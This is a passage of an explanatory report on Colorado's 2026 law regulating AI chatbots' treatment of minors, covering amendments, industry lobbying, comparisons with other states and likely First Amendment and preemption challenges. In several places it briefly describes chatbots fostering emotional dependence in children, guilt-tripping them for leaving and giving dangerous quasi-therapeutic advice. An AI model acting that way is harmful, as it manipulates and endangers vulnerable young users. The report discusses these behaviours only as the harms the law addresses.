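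A fourth amendment would have required operators to keep records of conversations "flagged as violating" the law for at least two years and give them to the attorney general on request, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *HB1263_L.013*. This could have helped the state a great deal, because chat logs are usually the best evidence in these cases. But the amendment didn't require companies to look for violations, so a company that flagged nothing would have had no records to keep. Searching carefully would have given the state more evidence to use against the company.

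Richardson's longest amendment would have required the attorney general to write rules by 1 January 2027. The Colorado General Assembly's *HB1263_L.017* lists the terms the rules would have had to clarify, including "technically feasible measures" and "simulate emotional dependence". The attorney general would also have had to consult large and small companies, academics and civil liberties groups, accept written comments for at least 60 days and hold a public hearing.

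This was probably the most useful of the rejected proposals. It addressed the complaint that Roberts and Frizell later made in the Senate, and it didn't commit the legislature to a definition that might soon be out of date. The Colorado Attorney General's Office is writing rules anyway, but without the amendment, a later attorney general could repeal them and not replace them.

The Senate rejected amendment L.025 on 8 May. This was almost certainly the amendment on the phrase "technically feasible" that Senator Mullica said he had supported, because the legislature's record lists no other Senate amendment as lost.

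### Google's part in the bill

Montoya believed that technology companies had shaped the bill "behind the scenes". The evidence that they had some influence is strong, but it doesn't establish how much of the text they wrote.

In March, Transformer, a publication about AI policy, compared Colorado's bill with bills in Arizona, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska. All six resembled a law that Oregon had just passed, but they also had similar provisions that favoured companies. Five of the six, including Colorado's, exempted chatbots built into another service. The bills also limited who could sue and carefully defined when a company had to treat a user as a child.

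Transformer inferred from these similarities that somebody had coordinated the bills. The inference is reasonable, since legislators in six states would be unlikely to arrive independently at the same exceptions. But states often copy one another's bills, and Camacho said his borrowed from other states. Similar wording can't show whether a company, another legislature or an advocacy group supplied it.

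Google had publicly supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and its representative suggested changes to the text at a hearing in Hawaii on 18 March. Transformer did not list Colorado among the states where Google had done so. It asked Google and the sponsors in each state about the exceptions and Google's role, but none replied.

Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, an industry group whose members include Google and OpenAI, said he had not seen a model bill, but that Google was "consistent on what they want to see" when it discussed individual provisions with lawmakers. If he is right, the bills could have become similar without anyone sending out a complete draft. The industry was not united behind every provision. The Chamber of Progress had objected to part of Hawaii's bill because it thought the rules on minors would push companies to verify ages or collect too much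 data.

In May, the Tech Oversight Project, a group that campaigns against the power of large technology companies, published a stronger accusation. Its newsletter *OpenAI's Mass Shooter Problem, Colorado Passes Big Tech's Chatbot Bill* reported that parents and advocates believed Google's lobbyists had written Colorado's bill. The newsletter cited no draft, email or witness as evidence.

NPR published its investigation of Google's role in state chatbot laws on 18 September 2026. According to Wilson's summary, NPR found that Google "played a role in shaping" the Colorado bill, which is a narrower claim than the newsletter's. A company can help shape a bill by sending a full text or by persuading a sponsor to change one definition.

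Mary Kate Morr, Healthier Colorado's communications director, told Wilson that the bill came out of an "extensive and diverse stakeholder process" with technology companies, mental health providers and teen advocates. She didn't name Google in the statement. Her account agrees with what Camacho said in February, so both the lead advocate and the lead House sponsor have confirmed that the industry was consulted, but it is still unclear who proposed which words.

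The bill was most favorable to companies as introduced. The House then removed the exemption for built-in chatbots and tightened several other provisions. If Google did much to shape the first draft, it lost several later arguments over the text.

Google may also have won back an exemption. The Colorado General Assembly's *HB1263_L.019*, which Senator Jodeh moved in committee, restored a narrower exemption that does not cover social media platforms. That wording helps Google, which puts Gemini into Gmail, more than it helps Meta, which puts its chatbot into Instagram. This is consistent with Google having influenced the bill, but a legislator who simply distrusted social media would have excluded the same platforms.

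The origin of "technically feasible" fits the theory less well. Camacho introduced the phrase in the Colorado General Assembly's *HB1263_L.008*, the same amendment that raised the penalty and added the escalation duty. In the debate that day, he said some of the sponsors' amendments would "even raise these standards", according to The Center Square. He may therefore have meant the phrase to be stricter than "reasonable", as Healthier Colorado still says it is. A company could have suggested the words to him for its own reasons, but it seems unlikely that he included them as a favour, because the rest of the amendment was so unwelcome to companies.

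### The veto campaign and the signing

Parents who wanted a veto had some reason to hope for one. Governor Polis was reluctant to sign state laws on AI because he preferred a single federal framework. In 2025 he had vetoed a bill that would have made social media companies take down accounts that sexually exploited minors or sold guns or drugs. He objected to that bill over privacy and innovation.

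Montoya wanted him to reject the chatbot bill for nearly the opposite reason, since she thought it required too little of companies. She told the Tech Oversight Project that she was "not optimistic" but had to hope, for Juliana and other children. Antonia Merzon of Blue Rising warned that the bill would write self-regulation into law.

Camacho had been more confident before the first hearing, when he said he had been talking to the governor's office and believed his bill had the administration's full support. He thought it helped that the bill dealt with one narrow problem and that other states had passed or were considering similar laws. He did not expect Congress to act soon. After the final House vote, Representative Mabrey urged Polis to sign the bill as soon as it reached his desk, in a statement that Healthier Colorado (2026) published.

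The bill reached Polis on 28 May, and he signed it the next day with students and community organizations beside him. The speed suggests that Camacho had judged him correctly. Montoya distrusted the bill because of the same features that made it acceptable to a governor wary of regulating AI, such as its narrow scope and the companies' involvement.

### The campaign to strengthen the law

On 13 October parents and Blue Rising called on the legislature to pass stronger protections in 2027. Attorney General Phil Weiser, then the Democratic candidate for governor, stood beside them. Polls favoured the Democrats by 12 percentage points, Wilson reported, and Colorado had last elected a Republican governor in 2002.

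Schott said the parents had legislation "coming up" to change the act's language and might seek other laws against harmful content. Montoya asked for a "robust, common-sense framework" that would develop with the technology. She saw a new governor as a big opportunity. Blue Rising also wanted legislators to revive the social media bill that Polis vetoed in 2025.

The parents still objected to how the first law was made. Schott said they had been "standing in the hallway" while technology companies influenced bills, and she asked for a seat at the table this time. The witness lists show that parents spoke at both hearings. But a few minutes of testimony on a finished bill gives parents much less influence than helping to draft it, which Montoya had hoped to do when first approaching lawmakers.

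Weiser was an unusual ally because his own department was writing the rules that would decide what the disputed words meant in practice. The parents pointed to his record, including his work on a $17 billion settlement with Meta. In his quoted remarks at the event, he said that young people were struggling and lonely and that "we've got to do something about it", but he didn't commit to removing "technically feasible" or to any other change in the act.

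The sponsors had already offered to revisit the wording, and Healthier Colorado calls the law a foundation it intends to keep building on. The two camps could therefore agree on some amendments despite disagreeing about the act itself. A ban on encouraging secrecy, with an exception for children in danger at home, would be a natural first step. Such a ban would need 33 votes in the 65-member House, ten more than Slaugh's motion received in April.

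## How it compares with other states' laws and what could block it

Supporters disagree slightly about how the act ranks. Healthier Colorado called it the strongest law of its kind for children in the country in the headline of its press release on the signing, but only "one of the strongest" in the text, where it cited the $20,000 penalty it believes applies. Representative Mabrey also called it "one of the strongest" in a statement the group published after the final House vote.

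Colorado's law is one of the strongest of its kind. It does more than any other state's law to make companies find out which users are children. But some other states let families sue, and Connecticut sets a stricter test for whether a company may offer a companion chatbot to a child.

### Other states' laws

Twelve states had passed chatbot laws by September 2026. *Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) describes a common structure, with a few rules for all users and further protections for minors. Tobey and colleagues count New York and Rhode Island as exceptions because their laws add no extra duties toward minors.

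The table compares Colorado's law with those of five other states. Most of the information comes from Tobey and colleagues' survey, but Idaho's date comes from the Idaho Legislature's *Senate Bill 1297* (2026).

| State | Chatbots covered | Must companies estimate ages? | Must they escalate repeated or severe crises? | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | Most public chatbots | Yes | Yes | 1 January 2027 |
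| California | Companion chatbots | No | No | Since 2026 |
| Oregon | Companion chatbots | No | Yes, using clinical expertise | 2027 |
| Washington | Companion chatbots | No | No | 2027 |
| Idaho | Most public chatbots | No | No | 1 July 2027 |
| Connecticut | Most public chatbots, though Eichen and Leong leave it out of the broadest group | No | No | 2027 |

Colorado's wide definition matters less for the largest products than it appears from the table. California's SB 243 defines a companion chatbot partly by whether it is *capable* of meeting a user's social needs and sustaining a relationship, so ChatGPT arguably qualifies even though most people use it for other things. Colorado's definition makes more difference for a plain chatbot with no personality or memory.

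Colorado most clearly goes further than other states by requiring companies to estimate users' ages. Most states protect a minor only when the company knows, or has reason to know, the user's age. Georgia also requires age estimates, but only in proportion to the risk that users will reach features that can produce sexually explicit content.

Colorado also restricts more kinds of sexual output than California. California's SB 243 requires reasonable measures to prevent sexually explicit *visual* material and statements telling a minor to engage in sexual conduct. A written erotic role-play with a 13-year-old might break neither rule, but the House version of Colorado's bill expressly covered erotic interactions.

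California, however, bars companies from offering a companion chatbot without a protocol for preventing it from producing suicide or self-harm content. The protocol must include referrals to a crisis service. Colorado requires a response to what the user writes, but doesn't clearly require companies to prevent the chatbot from producing such content. Several states also extend their protocols to other dangers, such as eating disorders or violence toward others.

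If a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after receiving crisis resources, Oregon requires the company to provide additional intervention based on "clinical best practices and expertise". Colorado has no such standard for what a company must do. Washington also goes further than Colorado by requiring companies to prevent chatbots from expressly claiming to be human to any user, including adults.

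Connecticut's law differs most from the others. It bars a company from offering minors a companion chatbot if it is "reasonably foreseeable" that the chatbot is capable of certain harmful interactions. A known risk of failure could therefore be enough to keep a chatbot from children, even if the company had taken every feasible measure and could still offer it under Colorado's act. This is close to what Cynthia Montoya wanted. The Connecticut rule also covers chatbots capable of offering minors mental health services, with narrow exceptions. It could apply to a "therapist" character that gives dangerous advice without claiming to have a licence, which Colorado's ban on false professional claims does not seem to cover.

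The drawback is that no company can show that its language model is incapable of harm, so companies may shut teenagers out of useful products too. In October 2025, California Governor Gavin Newsom gave a similar reason for vetoing a bill with a foreseeability test.

Colorado's exclusions are another weakness. Hawaii's law has no exceptions for business or narrow-purpose chatbots. EPIC, Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay criticized Colorado for exempting theme park chatbots, because children are likely to be their main users (*Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, Consumer Federation of America*, 2026). The groups also objected to the health-care exclusions, arguing that companies could follow both the chatbot act and health privacy law.

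The states' reporting requirements are more similar. California's annual reports also begin on 1 July 2027 and cover crisis referrals and protocols, but they go to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. Oregon's reports go to its health authority, while Washington requires companies to publish their protocols and referral counts on their own websites. Colorado's attorney general can demand further metrics, and Tobey and colleagues found no comparable guidance on compliance in the other states. Regulators and courts elsewhere may consult Colorado's rules.

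The other states' laws help families most through their enforcement provisions. A person injured by a violation of California's law can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Oregon also allows private suits, with damages of $1,000 per violation. Washington allows them through its general consumer protection law, but that law covers only injuries to "business or property", so it would do little for parents whose child had died. Idaho is closer to Colorado, since Transformer found that its bill, like some others, limited who could sue.

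### A stricter model

Winters, Williams and Bouffard (2026) wrote a model law, *People-First Chatbot Bill*, for the consumer advocates EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay. It would go well beyond any of these laws, covering all chatbots and users of every age, with no list of exclusions.

Its central rule makes a company liable for any injury its chatbot causes a user, even if the company took "all reasonable care". In a case like Juliana Peralta's, the family would still have to prove that the chatbot caused the injury, but the company couldn't argue in its defense that no better safeguard was technically feasible.

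The model bill would require an hourly notice that the user is talking to a chatbot, while Colorado's timed option requires one every three hours. It would bar companies from training their models on minors' messages, whereas the Colorado House version left that choice to the minor. Companies would also have to test for risks and publish safety information every month. Users could sue over violations of the privacy rules for $5,000 per violation or their actual losses, whichever is greater.

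The bill isn't stricter than other states' laws in every respect. It has no specific duty to refer a suicidal user to a crisis line and no specific rule against sexual conversations with children. It relies on the threat of lawsuits and on safety metrics that the attorney general would set. These give companies a strong reason to prevent injuries, but a family may have to wait until after a death to sue.

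Colorado's introduced bill seems to share some wording with this model. Both prohibited terms that indicate or imply that a chatbot's output comes from a licensed professional, and both listed accountants and a "certified financial fiduciary or planner". The model appeared in January 2026, a month before the Colorado bill. The sponsors may have copied it, or both may have drawn on an older text, since Winters and colleagues reused existing legislative language where they could. At least one passage in the bill matches a proposal from the industry's critics, which complicates the theory that Google wrote it.

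By July 2026, legislators in seven states had introduced the model bill. One committee had approved it, but no state had passed it. In July, members of Congress introduced a federal version, the People-First Chatbot Act.

### Is a chatbot's output speech?

No lawsuit against Colorado's chatbot act was publicly known by early December 2026. The most likely challenger is NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies that regularly sues states over online safety laws. In comments to the attorney general in July, NetChoice (2026) identified the parts of the act it considered constitutionally weak.

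The First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict speech or to force people to speak. When a law targets speech because of its content, courts usually apply "strict scrutiny", which requires the state to show that the law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. Most laws fail that test. Courts are more lenient toward rules that don't depend on content, and more lenient still when a state makes a business disclose uncontroversial facts about its product.

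If a chatbot's output isn't speech, Colorado can regulate it much as it would a dangerous toy. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway wrote in Megan Garcia's case against Character.AI that she was "not prepared" at that stage to hold that the output was speech. But she let the company invoke its users' right to receive speech. The case settled before an appeals court reviewed either point, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether chatbot output is speech.

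Companies can argue that they choose a model's training data and instructions, and that people value reading what it writes. Opponents can argue that no human chose or saw a sentence such as "I get so lonely when you're gone" before a child read it. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's decisions about which posts to show as expression. Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested in a separate opinion that decisions a company leaves to AI might be different.

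The companies' best argument is probably the one about users' interest in receiving answers, because it doesn't depend on software having anything to express. An adult who asks a chatbot about politics or illness has that interest regardless of who or what wrote the answer. A state defending its law should therefore prepare to justify it as a restriction on speech.

### xAI's suit against the earlier law

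xAI raised some of these questions when it sued Colorado on 9 April 2026 over the 2024 AI Act's rules on discrimination. According to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*, the company argued that developing a model is an "expressive act" and that Colorado was forcing it to change its training data and instructions. Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk’s xAI Sues Colorado Over AI Anti-Discrimination Law* (2026) quotes the complaint's charge that developers had to "embed the state's preferred views" in their systems. xAI also argued that the law was too vague and burdened interstate commerce.

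On 24 April the US Justice Department asked to join the case. It had never before joined a challenge to a state AI law, according to the National Law Review. Three days later the court suspended enforcement at the joint request of xAI and Colorado's attorney general.

The law firm Arnold & Porter's *Colorado narrows its AI law but the FTC says that's not enough* (2026) explains that the court granted the pause because the legislature was likely to replace the law. The court didn't decide whether xAI was right. The replacement, SB 26-189, removed the duties at the centre of the suit, so many of xAI's claims were about requirements that no longer existed.

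The case therefore set no precedent against the chatbot act. But if a court ruled that designing a model is protected expression, companies could use the same reasoning against Colorado's rules on emotional dependence, which also require changes to how a model behaves. Colorado would have a stronger defence this time, because courts have long accepted that protecting children is a compelling interest.

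### Which provisions are most exposed

The restriction on simulated emotional dependence is the most vulnerable to a legal challenge. NetChoice calls it "blatantly content-based", which is hard to deny, since the rule restricts messages only because of what they express.

Such a rule can be difficult to defend. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. It refused to create a new category of speech that states could keep from children, and it found that studies showing a correlation between games and aggression weren't enough to justify the ban. Much of the research on companion chatbots is also correlational, and many of the experiments involve adults.

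Colorado could answer that a chatbot, unlike a game, can learn about one child over months and then tell her that her friends don't understand her. It could also cite chat logs as direct evidence of what some bots wrote to children. These are good arguments for a narrow rule, but not for restricting anything as broad as "companionship".

NetChoice suggested narrower wording that would target outputs that discourage a minor's real-world relationships, claim exclusivity or "penalize disengagement". This would still cover a chatbot that tries to make a child feel guilty for saying goodbye. The attorney general could adopt most of this wording in the final rules without losing much important protection.

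The measures against sexual content are less vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge. In *Ginsberg v. New York* (1968), the Supreme Court let states keep some sexual material from minors even though adults could lawfully buy it. But that power doesn't cover every explicit passage, and material with serious value for older teenagers may be protected. A chatbot that discusses a sexual scene in a novel assigned at school would be a difficult case for Colorado.

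### Age checks

Courts disagree about age checks. In its July comments, NetChoice cited its successful challenges to age-verification laws in Arkansas, Mississippi and Louisiana. The Mississippi example is weaker than it sounds, because the Supreme Court had let the state enforce its law while the case continued (Bloomberg Law, *Colorado Social Media Warnings for Minors Blocked by Court*, 2025).

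In June 2025, in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age verification on pornographic websites. A year later, a federal appeals court sided with Ohio over a law restricting minors' use of social media. Masnick and Gellis criticize both decisions in *netchoice*, a collection of commentary on the technology site Techdirt. They argue that the Ohio court relied on alarming stories about social media and ignored evidence that complicates those stories.

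The Texas decision only partly helps Colorado. It concerned sites with a lot of material that minors have no right to see, whereas most of what a general chatbot writes is legal for anyone to read. But Colorado requires an estimate of age rather than proof, and its act doesn't bar minors from chatbots, so an adult whom a company mistakes for a child can still use the restricted version.

The state's August draft rules may be easier to challenge than the act. NetChoice wanted companies to be able to rely on a user's stated age unless they wilfully disregarded contrary information, but the Colorado Department of Law rejected that position. Each additional age check strengthens the argument that the state is making adults give up privacy to read lawful speech.

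A pending case in Vermont could show how courts will treat that argument. NetChoice has challenged a Vermont law that also takes effect at the start of 2027 and requires "proportionate" age checks. It complains that Vermont neither clearly defines that standard nor protects companies that choose one method over another (Sugue, 2026, *NetChoice sues Vermont over age code law*). Colorado's "commercially reasonable methods" are open to a similar objection, although the draft rules partly answer it by listing acceptable methods. NetChoice has also sued New York over its SAFE for Kids Act (Dickerson, 2026, *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids’ online laws*).

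### Required notices and reports

On 6 November 2025 Judge William Martínez temporarily blocked a separate Colorado law requiring social media companies to tell minors about the health effects of using their products. He found that the requirement likely violated the First Amendment, Bloomberg Law reported. Colorado appealed, and in May 2026 a bipartisan group of 18 attorneys general supported the state, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Throws Support Behind Colorado* (2026).

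NetChoice brought a similar case against New York in November 2026. In its announcement, *NetChoice Sues New York* (Foster, 2026), the association objects to "state-scripted" warnings. In the suit, it argues that New York is blocking protected speech by making users view messages about mental health harms, according to *New York hit with lawsuit over state's new social media warning label* (Mion, 2026).

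The chatbot act's main notice is much easier to defend than a warning about social media's effects on teenagers' health, because it states an undisputed fact, that the chatbot is AI, while researchers still disagree about those effects. A notice that chatbots damage children's mental health would be far more open to legal challenge.

The crisis referral should also be fairly safe, because a hotline number is factual and useful. The ban on false professional claims should be too, since states may prohibit businesses from misleading their customers. The ban on unpredictable rewards regulates a product feature more than a message.

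Annual reports carry a little more legal risk. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court found that California probably couldn't force social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech, because the reports would have required them to state opinions on controversial subjects. Counting suicide referrals involves much less opinion, but Colorado should be careful about asking companies to explain which emotional conversations they consider harmful.

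The Colorado General Assembly tried to reduce the constitutional risk by stating that nothing in the act authorizes content moderation inconsistent with the US Constitution. This may encourage judges to interpret ambiguous phrases narrowly, but it can't save a rule that is unconstitutional under every reasonable reading. Colorado law generally lets courts strike down one provision and keep the rest, so a company that got the rule on emotional dependence struck down would probably still have to offer crisis referrals.

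### Whether federal law could override it

Congress can override, or preempt, state law by setting a conflicting rule or by barring states from regulating a subject. An executive order alone can't preempt a state law, but it can direct federal lawyers to challenge the law and officials to propose legislation.

President Trump's Executive Order 14365, signed in December 2025, set up an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department and criticized Colorado's 2024 AI Act by name. It also directed White House advisers to draft a law that would override state AI laws but leave lawful state protections for child safety in place.

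This exception helps Colorado only in part, because it limits what the advisers should propose to Congress but not which state laws the task force may challenge. If Congress copied the exception, the act's rules for minors would be safer than its protections for adults, which companies could argue aren't about child safety.

In 2025, Congress considered a much broader ban, a proposal in that year's budget bill to stop states from regulating AI for ten years (Brookings, *States are legislating AI, but a moratorium could stall their progress*, 2025). The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in July 2025.

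A weak federal chatbot law may now be the more realistic threat to Colorado's law. The SAFE Bots Act, introduced in the House in December 2025, would require chatbots to tell minors that they are AI, provide crisis resources and suggest a break after three hours. As introduced, it would also override state laws on the same matters. Colorado could lose its notice and crisis protocol requirements for minors, and companies would argue that the state law's other duties also overlap with the federal ones.

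Attorney General Weiser has opposed another federal proposal, the KIDS Act, according to the title of his office's *Weiser joins coalition opposing KIDS Act, supports stronger online protections for children*. Other members of Congress want stricter rules than Colorado's. The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would ban AI companions for minors and require companies to verify ages. Federal rules this strict would do Colorado's children little harm even if they replaced the state's.

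Congress had not overridden Colorado's act by early December 2026. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, two days after the act's duties on chatbot companies begin. Any bill that hasn't passed by then will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress.
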